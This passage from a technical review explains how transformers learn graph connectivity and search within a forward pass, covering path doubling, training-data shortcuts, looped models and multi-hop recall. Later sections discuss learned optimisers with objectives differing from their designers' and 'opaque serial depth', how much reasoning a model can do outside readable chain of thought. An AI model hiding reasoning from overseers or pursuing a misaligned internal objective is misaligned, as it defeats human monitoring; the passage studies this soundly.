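The vectors in these causal models also clustered by each vertex's distance from the centre. Merging paths might produce such clusters, but so might other methods, and the study did not trace individual merges. Diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, learned the same task from far fewer examples. They avoided the long search by writing the path backwards from the goal, one hop at a time.

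Other models find paths without merging. *Spectral Journey* (2025) describes a transformer trained to predict shortest paths that learned to compare distances between embeddings instead of extending paths layer by layer. It also cites earlier models, trained to find any path in a directed acyclic graph, that compared vertex embeddings in a similar way. The models of Yao and colleagues, which recalled facts from their weights, showed the pattern of a search that follows one link after another. Changing the first intermediate fact had the most effect in the first layer, while changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3.

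*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) identifies "token merging" and memorised structure as the main mechanisms in its models. The balance between them varies with the task and model size. Token merging is a broader term than path merging, so this result does not establish that those models double their paths.

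## Which training data lead to a general algorithm

Saparov and colleagues' models all had the same architecture, so each could have solved the task with the right weights. Only the model trained on balanced graphs did well on all three kinds of graph, so the training data must have determined whether training found those weights. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such differences to the diameter of the training graphs. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies looped models that run for more loops after training than during it.

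### Success on random graphs, failure on two chains

Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and a width of 512 on a billion random undirected graphs of 20 vertices. Each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. Each token was a row of the adjacency matrix with an extra 1 on the diagonal, so the token for a vertex marked that vertex and its neighbours. The model had to predict for every pair of vertices whether a path joins them, and a graph counted as solved only if every prediction was right.

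The model solved nearly all new random graphs of the same kind, but almost no graphs made of two separate ten-vertex chains or cliques (groups in which every vertex has an edge to every other). More layers and an extensive search over training settings did not help. The failure on cliques is more surprising because every connected pair shares an edge, so the correct answer is a copy of the input.

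### Why the reach can triple with each layer

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues analysed a simpler model, the disentangled transformer. It has no feedforward networks, and each layer appends its output to the token's vector instead of adding it. The vectors start as h₀ = [I, A], where A is the adjacency matrix with ones on the diagonal and I is the identity matrix, which tells each token its own vertex. Each layer then computes

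hᵣ₊₁ = [hᵣ, (1/n) · ReLU(hᵣ W hᵣᵀ) hᵣ],

where W is the layer's weight matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. At the end, the model adds up all the n × n blocks in h, and a positive entry (i, j) means that i and j are connected.

If W is the identity matrix, the first layer's scores are h₀h₀ᵀ = I + A². Multiplying them by h₀ gives the blocks I + A² and A + A³. An entry of A³ is positive exactly when a path of at most three hops joins the two vertices, so one layer covers three hops. The next layer cubes A³ in the same way and covers nine hops, so d layers cover 3ᵈ.

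Here, a vertex copies the list of any vertex whose list overlaps with its own. In path doubling, it copies only from vertices on its own list, which limits its reach to 2ᵈ. On the chain 1–2–3–4, vertex 1 starts with the list {1, 2} and vertex 3 with {2, 3, 4}. Both lists contain 2, so vertex 1 copies vertex 3's list, even though vertex 3 is not on its own, and adds vertex 4, three hops away. In general, two lists that each extend r hops overlap if their vertices are up to 2r hops apart, and the copied list extends another r, so a vertex's reach grows from r to as much as 3r hops.

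This works only because the edges have no direction. In the directed graph 1→2←3, the lists of 1 and 3 also share vertex 2, but no path leads from 1 to 3. A directed version would have to store both the vertices that each vertex leads to and those that lead to it.

For a chain of 1,000 vertices, tripling takes seven layers and doubling takes ten rounds. The depth is logarithmic in both cases. In the disentangled transformer, however, the width doubles with every layer, so after seven layers each of the 1,000 tokens holds 256,000 numbers.

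Ye and colleagues prove that 3ᵈ is also the largest diameter that d layers can handle if all weights are nonnegative and the graph has at least (7/3) · 3ᵈ + 2 vertices. If the model never gives an unconnected pair a positive score, its reach at most triples per layer, so it misses pairs that are 3ᵈ + 1 hops apart. If it does give an unconnected pair a positive score on some graph, that error depends on at most 4 · 3ᵈ⁻¹ vertices. Nonnegative weights can't cancel the error, so it remains when we add a chain of 3ᵈ + 1 hops among the other vertices. In both cases, the model fails on some graph of diameter 3ᵈ + 1.

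Trained models also had these distance limits, although training did not force their weights to be nonnegative. A two-layer disentangled transformer, trained on graphs of 24 vertices, was at least 99% accurate on pairs up to nine hops apart but not beyond. With three layers and 64 vertices, the limit was 27 hops. The standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of nine hops, but this is only an observation, because the theorem does not cover feedforward networks. Yehudai and colleagues' two-layer construction shows that very large feedforward networks can overcome the limit.

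### The degree shortcut

A chain of ten vertices has a diameter of nine, so two layers are enough for a graph of two such chains, and the failure must come from training. Renumbering a graph's vertices should not change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if the weights are nonnegative and every layer treats all vertices alike, however they are numbered, then each n × n block of W is a multiple of I plus a multiple of J, the all-ones matrix.

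The I part counts how many vertices two lists share, which leads to powers of A and so to the correct algorithm. The J part multiplies the lengths of the two lists, regardless of what is on them. A vertex's list starts with length equal to its degree plus one, so the J part gives high scores to pairs in which both vertices have many neighbours. This is a useful guess on random graphs, where vertices with many neighbours are usually all in the one large component.

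For example, the guess fails on a graph with seven vertices in which 1–2–3–4 is a chain and 5, 6 and 7 form a separate triangle. The lists of vertices 1 and 4 have two entries each, and the others have three.

| Pair | Connected? | Product of list lengths | Entry of A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | yes | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | no | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 |

The shortcut scores the unconnected pair higher than the connected one, so no threshold can classify both correctly. The entries of A³ separate the two pairs correctly, and a single layer can compute A³. On two cliques of equal size, the shortcut gives every pair the same score.

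### How the training graphs affect the shortcut

Ye and colleagues assume a loss that turns each pair's score into a probability q that the pair is connected. If training slightly increases the weight of the shortcut, the loss changes in proportion to

Σ(unconnected pairs) s − Σ(connected pairs) s · (1 − q)/q,

where s ≥ 0 is the rate at which the change raises that pair's score. The first sum is a penalty for false connections, and the second is a reward for connections that the model was not yet sure of. For a connected pair with q = 0.1, the factor (1 − q)/q is 9. At q = 0.9 it is only 1/9.

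Early in training, q is small for nearly all connected pairs, so the rewards are large and the shortcut grows along with the algorithm. In a one-layer model, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, if all the training graphs are within capacity (diameter at most 3ᵈ), the algorithm can raise q for every connected pair. The rewards fade, while the penalties from disconnected graphs remain and reduce the shortcut. But if a connected pair is more than 3ᵈ hops apart, the algorithm gives it a score of zero. Only the shortcut can raise q for that pair, so the reward for using it remains large.

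The data must also include disconnected graphs. Every pair of nodes in a connected graph is connected, so training on such a graph never penalises the shortcut, and a model trained only on connected graphs could always output yes.

The theorem is weaker than this account suggests. It proves that the shortcut's weight goes to zero if the penalties outweigh the rewards wherever training settles, but it does not prove that graphs within capacity meet this condition. For graphs beyond capacity, the theorem shows that the shortcut helps if the whole graph is connected. In the main experiment, however, nearly all the training graphs beyond capacity must have been disconnected, because a graph with 20 vertices and an edge probability of 0.08 has about four isolated vertices on average. For disconnected graphs beyond capacity, either the rewards or the penalties could be larger.

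### Matching the diameter to the depth

Removing the graphs beyond capacity from the training data fixes this. Ye and colleagues first tried it with one-layer disentangled transformers on graphs of eight vertices, where the capacity is three hops. After the removal, the I part made up nearly 100% of the squared weights.

The largest diameter in the training data also affected the results. Models trained on diameters up to 2 solved the shorter test chains but not the longer ones, although they had the capacity for both. Models trained on diameters up to 4 struggled with all test chains. A maximum diameter of 3, exactly the model's capacity, worked best overall. Including a small share of graphs beyond capacity did no harm, and the model still solved all test chains as long as the I part made up more than about 90% of the squared weights.

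The restriction also worked for the standard two-layer transformer on 20-vertex graphs. When trained only on graphs of diameter up to 9, the model generalised to the two chains, on which the model trained without the restriction had failed. It also did better on the two cliques.

The failure on chains and cliques persisted when Ye and colleagues added layers, which fits the explanation less well. Three layers have a capacity of 27 hops, and a graph of 20 vertices has a diameter of at most 19, so no training graph was beyond capacity and the shortcut should have disappeared. They argue that the data must also contain graphs at the limit of the model's capacity. The experiment with diameters up to 2 supports this, but the theorem does not explain it. The evidence therefore favours data whose hardest graphs just match the depth, but it is still unclear why easier data fail in deeper models.

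### A random walk with three times as many steps per loop

Merrill and Sabharwal's looped transformer adapts its depth to the graph, but its weights are constructed in a proof rather than learned. Yang and colleagues train one attention layer with K loops, freeze its weights, and run it for T loops on harder graphs.

The input matrix M describes a random walk. In a graph whose largest degree is Δ, a walker moves to each neighbour with probability 1/(2Δ) and otherwise stays where it is. Entry (i, j) of Mˢ is the probability that a walker starting at i is at j after s steps. The training target is the limit of this entry as s grows. In that limit, the walker is equally likely to be at any node in its component, so the target is 1 divided by the size of the component if i and j are connected, and 0 if they are not.

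On the chain 1–2–3, for example, the probability that a walker starting at vertex 1 is at vertex 3 rises towards the target of one third, from 12.5% after three steps to 29.6% after nine and 33.3% after 27.

With ideal weights, each loop cubes its matrix, as a layer of the disentangled transformer does, so t loops give M to the power 3ᵗ. To test whether i and j are connected, the model divides entry (i, j) by the geometric mean of entries (i, i) and (j, j). In the experiments, i and j count as connected if the result is above 1/2.

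The number of random-walk steps triples with each loop, but on a long chain a walk needs about four times as many steps to spread twice as far. So each loop multiplies the length of chain that the model can recognise by about √3, or 1.7. A chain of 4,096 vertices takes 15 loops, compared with 12 rounds of path doubling, but the number of loops is still logarithmic in the length of the chain.

### Why too many loops create false connections

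Yang and colleagues prove that if the training data treat all vertices alike and the initial weights are positive and symmetric, everything that training changes about the output comes down to a single number γ. After t loops, the output is

g · M^(3ᵗ) + (1 − g) · U, with g = γ^((3ᵗ − 1)/2),

where U is the matrix in which every entry is 1/n. If γ is 1, the output is the exact power of M. If γ is less than 1, the output also contains a uniform background, which gives every pair a positive score, connected or not.

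Training makes γ slightly less than 1 because K loops do not quite reach the target, and a little background reduces the remaining squared error. The best value of g after K loops is κ/(κ + δ), where κ is the average number of components minus one and δ is the average squared error of M^(3ᴷ). This is harmless at K loops, but the exponent in g roughly triples with each further loop.

In one example, Yang and colleagues trained a model with three loops on eight chains of four vertices and tested it on two chains of 16 vertices. At six loops the model got every pair right. It missed connections with too few loops and joined the two chains with too many. For a fully trained model, their formula puts g at 0.9998 after three loops, 0.994 after six, 0.61 after ten and 0.22 after eleven. The formula guarantees correct answers from six to ten loops, but at eleven the background is strong enough to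 create false connections.

Random graphs with 128 vertices showed the same pattern. Accuracy rose with the number of test loops and then fell.

Extra loops do not always have this effect. In *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (2026), a trained layer learns to find the main direction of variation in a data set by repeated multiplication. In the paper's tests with up to 25 loops, longer training brought the model's error closer to that of the exact method.

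### More training loops than the graphs need

Training with more loops than the training graphs require increases the number of useful test loops. The extra training loops make the leftover error δ tiny and move γ closer to 1. In the example with four-vertex chains, training with four loops instead of three extends the guaranteed range on the same test graph from 10 to 27 loops.

Yang and colleagues define the hardness H of a graph as the number of loops after which their proof guarantees that all its connected pairs score above the threshold. If K and H grow together, the model can safely run on the order of H · 3^(K−H) extra loops. For long training chains of s vertices, the model can solve chains of nearly s² vertices if K = H, and of nearly s⁴ vertices if K = H + 1.

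The test used graphs with 8,192 vertices and chains of up to 4,096 vertices. The table gives the longest chain each model solved without failing at any shorter length.

| Training chain | H (approx.) | K = H − 2 | K = H − 1 | K = H | K = H + 1 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 vertices | 5 | 18 | 56 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 1,000 |
| 21 vertices | 6 | 32 | 96 | 1,549 | 4,096 | 96 |
| 34 vertices | 7 | 56 | 245 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 56 |
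| 56 vertices | 8 | 98 | 618 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 31 |
| 93 vertices | 9 | 173 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 32 |

The last column agrees with the findings of Ye and colleagues. With five training loops, longer training chains mostly made the model worse. After training on chains of 93 vertices, it could not solve even chains of that length. Rare hard graphs also limit the guarantee. If a share ε of the training graphs is harder than H, the guaranteed number of extra loops is at most of order log(1/ε). Doubling that limit requires reducing the share from, say, one in a thousand to one in a million.

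The gains in the table are less impressive than they look. Yang and colleagues chose the number of test loops for each model using its results on the test chains, although their theorem shows how to choose it from the training data alone. More importantly, the weights in this experiment started as identity matrices, for which γ is 1. The untrained model therefore already solves chains of every length, given enough loops, and training could only make it worse at this. The table shows that models trained with more loops lose less of this ability.

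A less favourable start leaves more for training to learn, but it makes training with many loops difficult. When γ starts at about 0.96, g is just under a fifth after four loops and less than a millionth after six, so almost no information about the graph reaches the output and the gradient nearly vanishes. In a test with graphs of 128 vertices and a small computing budget, training with four loops gave the best results from this start. With ten times the budget, six loops also worked, but eight still brought no improvement. When γ started at about 0.999, training with four, six or eight loops succeeded on the small budget, but that model could already solve fairly hard graphs before training.

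### How far these results carry over

Both studies give the model a full row of n numbers per token, so the width grows with the graph. The lower bound from the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture therefore doesn't apply to these models, and they don't have to assemble the graph from a list of edges. The weight matrices also have a fixed size, so a larger graph would need a new model. When Yang and colleagues test longer chains, they keep the total number of vertices the same as in training.

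Training also provides far more feedback than usual, because a graph of 20 vertices comes with correct answers for all 190 pairs, including those connected by the short paths that make up longer ones. A model that learns from one answer per graph, as Saparov and colleagues' models did, has to discover these intermediate results itself. Neither study tests whether limiting the diameter is enough for such a model to learn a general algorithm.

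Both methods also depend on undirected edges. In the directed chain 1→2→3, a random walker that starts at vertex 1 eventually reaches vertex 3 and stays there. The probability of finding it at vertex 2 falls towards zero even though vertex 2 is reachable from vertex 1, so the target that works for undirected graphs would be wrong.

The models in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* had to store a single directed graph in their weights, and the graph's shape mattered in a different way. They did well on two-dimensional grids, where comparing the coordinates of two vertices shows whether one leads to the other. They struggled when the graph consisted of many separate chains, and making the model larger helped less than making the chains longer.

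## How large a search one forward pass can hold

The size of a search can be measured by how many hops ahead it looks, how many vertices it covers, and how good a step it chooses. With path doubling, the number of hops grows exponentially with the transformer's depth, but coverage and step quality may not grow in the same way. Looking 32 hops ahead covers 33 vertices on a chain, but would cover about 8.6 billion in a tree where every vertex has two children. Even a search that covers every vertex may choose a poor step if it uses a plain reachability table, which records whether a vertex can be reached but not how far away it is.

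### Depth-first search, one written move at a time

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies how far a transformer can look ahead before each move of a depth-first search. A vertex's children are the vertices its outgoing edges lead to. The search moves from the current vertex to an unvisited child, or back to the vertex it came from if there is none. Each forward pass writes the next vertex, so the chain of thought records the search. The input lists each edge as three tokens (its start, its end and a separator), followed by the goal and the starting vertex.

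One layer is poorly suited even to the simplest part of this task, naming the end of the only edge that leaves the current vertex. The last token can find the current vertex among the edge starts, but the token it finds there does not yet contain the other end of the edge. Ma and Sojoudi prove that for one layer to do this on a graph with M edges, the number of heads times the width times the bits per number must be at least of order M. In a dense graph with N vertices, M is of order N².

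Like the proof of the earlier one-layer bound for connectivity, this proof has two people exchange partial sums. Alice holds M bits, and Bob wants to know one of them. They build a graph with one edge per bit, and each bit decides which of two vertices its edge ends at. Bob makes the edge for his chosen bit start at the current vertex. Alice's sums do not depend on his choice, because the last token is the same whichever edge he picks. With her sums, Bob can complete the forward pass and learn his bit. Because Alice doesn't know which bit he wants, her message must contain all M bits.

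This bound depends on the encoding. If each edge were a single token containing both endpoints, one attention head could look up the answer.

In a two-layer model, the first layer copies the start of each edge into the token for its end. In the second layer, one head adds up the ends of all edges that leave the current vertex and subtracts every vertex already in the written record, so only unvisited children keep a positive score. Another head attends to all recorded steps into and out of the current vertex. Each trip to a child and back cancels out, leaving the vertex from which the search first arrived. Going forward has a higher weight than going back, so the model goes back only when no unvisited child remains.

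The vectors in this construction have 4N + 3 numbers of about log N bits each. Ma and Sojoudi justify this width by noting that N vertices have 2ᴺ possible visited sets, so a vector that stores such a set needs at least N bits. But the written record already contains the visited set, one vertex per token. With unmasked attention and an extra layer, the token for each edge could look up whether its own endpoint is in the record, which takes only about log N bits per token. The argument therefore applies only to models that run depth-first search by gathering the visited set in one vector.

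### A look-ahead that doubles with every layer

Ma and Sojoudi then add layers that look ahead. For every edge u→v, the token for its end stores two lists. The source memory contains the vertices that u can reach within r hops, and the child memory contains those that v can reach within r hops. The first layer copies the endpoints and the goal, and the second fills in both memories for r = 1. Each layer from the third to the second-last doubles r, and the last layer chooses the move. With k layers, r is therefore 2^(k−3). The move to the child is a hop too, so the look-ahead is

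L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

To double r, each token finds every edge that starts at a vertex on the list and adds that edge's source memory to both of its own memories. The child memory can then be used to determine whether v leads to the goal, which is the final question, even if v has no outgoing edges and so no source memory. An unvisited child gets a score of 6 if the goal is in its memory and 2 otherwise, and the vertex to return to gets 1. A bonus of less than 1/4 breaks ties in favour of lower vertex numbers.

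Suppose the search is at vertex 3 and the goal is 9 in the earlier graph, which has a path from 1 to 9 and a dead end 3→10→11. Vertex 4 is five hops from the goal. With six layers, r is 8, so 4 qualifies and 10 does not. With five layers, r is 4 and neither child qualifies, so the search takes the child with the lower number. That choice happens to be correct in this graph, but if 4 and 10 swapped numbers, the search would waste four moves in the dead end.

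This choice needs a look-ahead of only 2 by Saparov and colleagues' definition, but Ma and Sojoudi's rule cannot make use of the wrong branch ending early. The rule checks which children reach the goal and does not rule out a branch when that branch's memory stops growing.

The table gives the look-ahead for four depths, and the number of bits the proof allows for each memory entry in a graph with 1,000 vertices.

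| Layers k | Radius r | Look-ahead L | Bits per entry, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 148 |
| 8 | 32 | 33 | 650 |
| 12 | 512 | 513 | 10,698 |

The entries need so many bits because they are counts rather than zeros and ones. Each doubling multiplies counts together, and this architecture never resets them to 1. The theorem states that precision is of order log N for any fixed k, but the omitted constant is proportional to 2^(k−3), so precision grows as fast as the look-ahead. A standard transformer layer avoids this growth because its feedforward network can replace every positive count with 1, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, though each memory still needs one entry per vertex.

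### When a longer look-ahead makes the search slower

Ma and Sojoudi's test establishes whether a child can reach the goal within r hops, but not which child is nearest to it. They stress that the test does not find shortest paths or make the search exponentially more efficient. In their example, the edges are u→v, u→g and v→g, where g is the goal. With three layers, both v and g pass the test. If v has the lower number, the search goes there first and takes two moves to reach a goal that is one hop from u.

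More layers can make the search much longer, because the test also counts routes through vertices the search has already visited. Suppose u has an edge to the goal and edges to 998 other vertices, each with a single edge back to u. With three layers, only the goal qualifies, and the search takes one move. With four or more, the other 998 vertices also qualify, since each leads to the goal in two hops through u. If they all have lower numbers than the goal, the search enters each one, finds only the visited vertex u, and turns back. It makes 1,997 moves, as many as a search in the same order with no look-ahead.

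Ma and Sojoudi also analyse a stronger rule, which their construction does not implement. It measures distances only along unvisited vertices and, among the children within range, picks the one nearest the goal. If n vertices are reachable from the start, with n at least L + 2, the worst-case ratio of the shortest distance to the number of moves is

(L + 1) / (2n − L − 3).

In the worst case, the goal is one hop beyond the look-ahead and the search first tries a long dead-end chain. On a graph of 1,000 vertices, the search then makes 1,995 moves with three layers, 1,964 with eight and 1,484 with twelve. Each extra hop of look-ahead saves only one move, so look-ahead helps little until it is comparable to the size of the graph.

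### What gradient descent learns

The learning theorem in the same paper covers only the two-layer search without look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and the value matrices of the second, and train the matrices that determine the second layer's attention scores. All training examples come from one small graph with its vertices renumbered at random. One vertex of this graph has several children, and the search visits each in turn and comes back.

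Because the vertices are interchangeable in the data, the symmetry that Ye and colleagues used applies here too. Each of the four trained matrices then has only two distinct values, so training changes only eight numbers. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), the weights for moving forward grow like 2 log t with training time t, and those for going back grow like log t. The model therefore becomes more likely to move to an unvisited child than to turn back. Its worst-case loss over all graphs with N vertices falls almost as fast as 1/t.

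The theorem requires initial weights that already favour matching vertices slightly. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the trained weights gave a correct move at all 64,325 test positions from 300 random graphs with cycles. Most positions were correct early in training, but the last ones took about 500 times as long to become correct. In these positions, an edge also led from the current vertex back to the one the search had come from.

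In their discussion of related work, Ma and Sojoudi say that gradient-based training can reach the k-layer construction. Their theorem does not support this, because it does not cover layers that double the radius. The evidence that training can find such layers comes from experiments like those of Saparov and colleagues.

### How much room the reachable sets need

An arbitrary reachable set, like a visited set, takes one bit per vertex to store. At 16 bits per number, a token's vector in Llama 3.1 70B has 131,072 bits, so it could store an arbitrary subset of the vertices in a graph with at most 131,072 vertices. The limit for a real model would be far lower, because it also uses its vectors for other things and cannot read every bit separately.

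How soon this limit matters depends on the shape of the graph. On a chain of 131,072 vertices, doubling can continue for 17 rounds before the vector is full. In a binary tree, 131,071 vertices are within 16 hops of the root, a distance path doubling reaches in four rounds. A fifth round would need room for 8.6 billion vertices, because doubling the radius roughly squares the number of vertices. The sets therefore outgrow the vector long before a large model runs out of layers.

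Spreading the sets over many tokens avoids the limit on width but makes the input longer. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, for example, needs two million padding tokens for a graph with 128 vertices.

Some sets need fewer bits. There are about 2^1,468 ways to choose 100 vertices out of a million, so about 1,468 bits are enough to identify any set of that size. In a tree whose edges lead away from the root, we can number the vertices in the order a depth-first search visits them. The vertices reachable from any given vertex then have consecutive numbers, so the first and last numbers are enough to describe the set.

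General directed graphs have no such short description. Suppose all edges lead from one half of the vertices to the other half. Each of the n²/4 possible edges can be present or absent, and every combination gives different reachable sets. If each vertex stores a label, and any two labels determine whether one vertex leads to the other, the labels need at least n²/4 bits in total, or n/4 bits per vertex on average.

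The graph must also fit in the input. At three tokens per edge, a million tokens describe about 333,000 edges. A look-ahead of 513 hops is useful only if the input contains paths of that length.

### Graphs given by rules

Many searches take place in graphs that nobody writes out. The rules of a board game, for example, fit on a few pages but determine which positions can follow from any given one. If every position allows 30 moves, there are 30¹⁰ sequences of ten moves, or about 5.9 × 10¹⁴. The game tree to that depth, which also includes the positions reached in fewer moves, has about 6.1 × 10¹⁴ positions.

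The obstacle would be memory, not the number of layers. Even a single reachable set, with one bit per position, would take 76 terabytes. The base-2 logarithm of 6.1 × 10¹⁴ is about 49, so path doubling needs at most 50 rounds for any graph of this size, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need 118 layers. This tree is only ten moves deep, so four rounds are enough.

A conventional game program generates positions one after another and discards nearly all of them. Like Savitch's algorithm, it saves memory by taking more time. A single forward pass cannot do this on the same scale because it has a fixed number of sequential steps. A model that writes out its reasoning can do so by examining one line of play after another.

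Padded looped transformers whose depth is a power of log N cannot solve reachability for all graphs given by rules, and the proof does not rely on a conjecture. A short circuit that computes which vertices are joined by an edge can define a graph with exponentially many vertices. Deciding whether such a graph contains a path between two given vertices is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. The transformers solve only problems in NC, and a machine can solve any problem in NC with memory that is a power of log N. The space hierarchy theorem shows that some problems in PSPACE need more memory than that, so a PSPACE-complete problem cannot be in NC.

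Search is also harder against an opponent, because a path to a winning position does not guarantee a win when the opponent chooses every other move. Deciding whether a player can force a win is P-complete even when the whole graph is in the input, so logarithmic depth is probably not enough. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a similar result from 1987 about planning when actions have random outcomes, and concludes that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

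A model may still choose good moves by recognising what kind of position it faces. Ma and Sojoudi suggest that large trained models do something like this, using approximate search and heuristics, unlike the exact construction in their paper. The look-ahead formula then does not describe the quality of the chosen move, which depends on how good the model's learned estimates are.

### Whether merging paths counts as search

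In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define a trained model as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that do well on an objective that it represents explicitly. They are concerned that this objective may differ from the one the model's designers trained it for.

Path merging arguably does not meet this definition. Ma and Sojoudi's construction copies the goal to every token in the first layer but does not use it until the last. The layers in between compute the same reachable sets whatever the goal is. They don't generate plans, score them or reject bad ones. The last layer then uses the goal to look up a single entry in those sets.

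However, the definition does not require a system to evaluate plans one at a time or to use the goal early. A route planner that calculates all distances first and then looks up the best turn is still choosing among routes. The last layer in Ma and Sojoudi's construction compares several possible moves, tests each against an explicitly stored goal, and favors those that pass. If the goal changes, it chooses a different move.

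Each argument is right about a different part of the network. The doubling layers contain no objective, so they are not an optimiser on their own. The complete transformer fits the wording, but only weakly, because it chooses among the children of one vertex and its criterion has just two values. A version that stored distances and chose the nearest child would fit better. Neither version is a good example of the problem that concerns Hubinger and colleagues, because the goal comes from the prompt rather than from training.

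To test how a trained model uses the goal, we could keep the graph fixed, change only the goal, and see in which layer the reachable sets first change. If they stay the same until the last layers, the model computes a general map first. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model climbs from the goal towards the root, so the goal matters from the start, but the climb involves no choice between alternatives.

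### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The small models in which researchers traced path merging were given only graphs, with every edge in the input. Each edge therefore had tokens at which the model could combine it with other edges before producing an answer.

A pretrained language model often has to recall the links from its weights instead, as Yao and colleagues' models did. To name the capital of the country where someone was born, it usually has to identify the country before it can look up the capital. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), studies of such questions have found that early layers identify the intermediate entity and later layers use it to complete the answer. This resembles a one-hop search more than path doubling.

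Some questions with several hops don't require several steps, however. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether language models split such a question into single hops or represent the combined relation directly. If the two ends of a chain often appear together in a model's training data, the model may be able to connect them without working through the links in between.

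*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled out this kind of memorisation by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without written reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts learned separately. They could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one, and could combine two invented facts that appeared together in a prompt or a training document. Success with facts in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine facts stored in its weights.

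Newer models can do more. In an informal test in September 2026, Subramani gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 24 prompts, at least 20 times each, and told them to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Four of the questions involved the same capital, whose airport is named after an inventor. The models had to name the chemical element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each question identified the capital in a different way.

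| How the question identified the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name: Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three. The decline in the table is consistent with each lookup using up some of the layers, but errors that accumulate from one hop to the next could also produce it. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, and it does not show how either model found its answers. Both models failed completely at decoding a short cipher from an example.

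The gap between the models may be larger on mathematics. Subramani mentions early estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve problems that take people about 30 minutes, compared with two to three minutes for earlier models. But human working time is a poor measure of sequential steps. Subramani estimates that the questions Astra got wrong would take people who know the facts less than two minutes to answer.

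Blank tokens can also help. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer relatively easy competition problems immediately. Adding meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. Models released before 2024 had not benefited from filler. Like the padding tokens in the theory, the extra text gives the model more room for parallel work but no more layers. Repeating the problem also helps, possibly because the causal mask allows only tokens in a second copy to attend to the whole problem.

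These tests measure what a model can do when it has to answer at once, whereas *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines how far ahead models plan while they write out their reasoning. Using 12 data sets, it trains a small adapter to predict later tokens, the final answer and the length of the reasoning from the model's internal vectors at each step. It found no global plan. The models might still be able to plan further than they did, because a model that can write down its next step has little need to work out the whole route beforehand.

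### How much sequential work fits between two written tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure, opaque serial depth, of how much sequential work a model can do without writing anything down. They break a network into elementary operations with at most two inputs each, such as addition or multiplication. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of these operations between two points that people can read, such as two written tokens. Adding n numbers contributes log₂ n operations to a chain, because many of the additions can happen at once.

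For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. Input length accounts for only 340 of the operations in the largest model.

These numbers are much larger than the number of reasoning steps a model can take. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules for counting operations. They approximate the depth of a standard transformer as

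layers × (4⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ N⌉ + 17),

where m is the width and N the number of tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B with 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × 86 = 6,880. Each layer counts for 86 operations, most of which are needed to add up long lists of products. One round of path doubling in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction therefore counts for 172, and the 6,880 operations correspond to only 31 rounds of doubling, or to about 80 single hops.

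None of the open models with written reasoning that Sheffield and colleagues examined has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Other designs could increase it quickly. A looped transformer multiplies depth by the number of loops, and a model like Coconut, which passes on a vector instead of a word, multiplies it by the number of such steps.

The limit also depends on whether people can read a model's intermediate steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) studies a model that revises a whole stretch of text over many steps, and reports a limit of 608,016 if the intermediate drafts count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable. The lower figure is close to the 21,235 of the comparable Gemma 4 model.

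According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the depth of Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, and they mention reports that it may be a looped transformer. Subramani suggests that loops could explain Astra's success with chains of facts, because a second pass through the same layers gives the model another chance to look up a fact stored there. An ordinary transformer can't look up a fact stored only in its early layers once it has passed them.

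How much a model gains from twice as many layers depends on whether the links are in its weights or in the prompt. If it looks up facts in its weights one after another, it can follow about twice as many hops. If the graph is in the prompt and the model doubles the length of its paths at each step, its reach grows from 2ʳ hops to 2²ʳ, for example from 32 to 1,024, provided there is room to store the sets. Neither the measurements of opaque serial depth nor Subramani's accuracy figures show which method a model uses.
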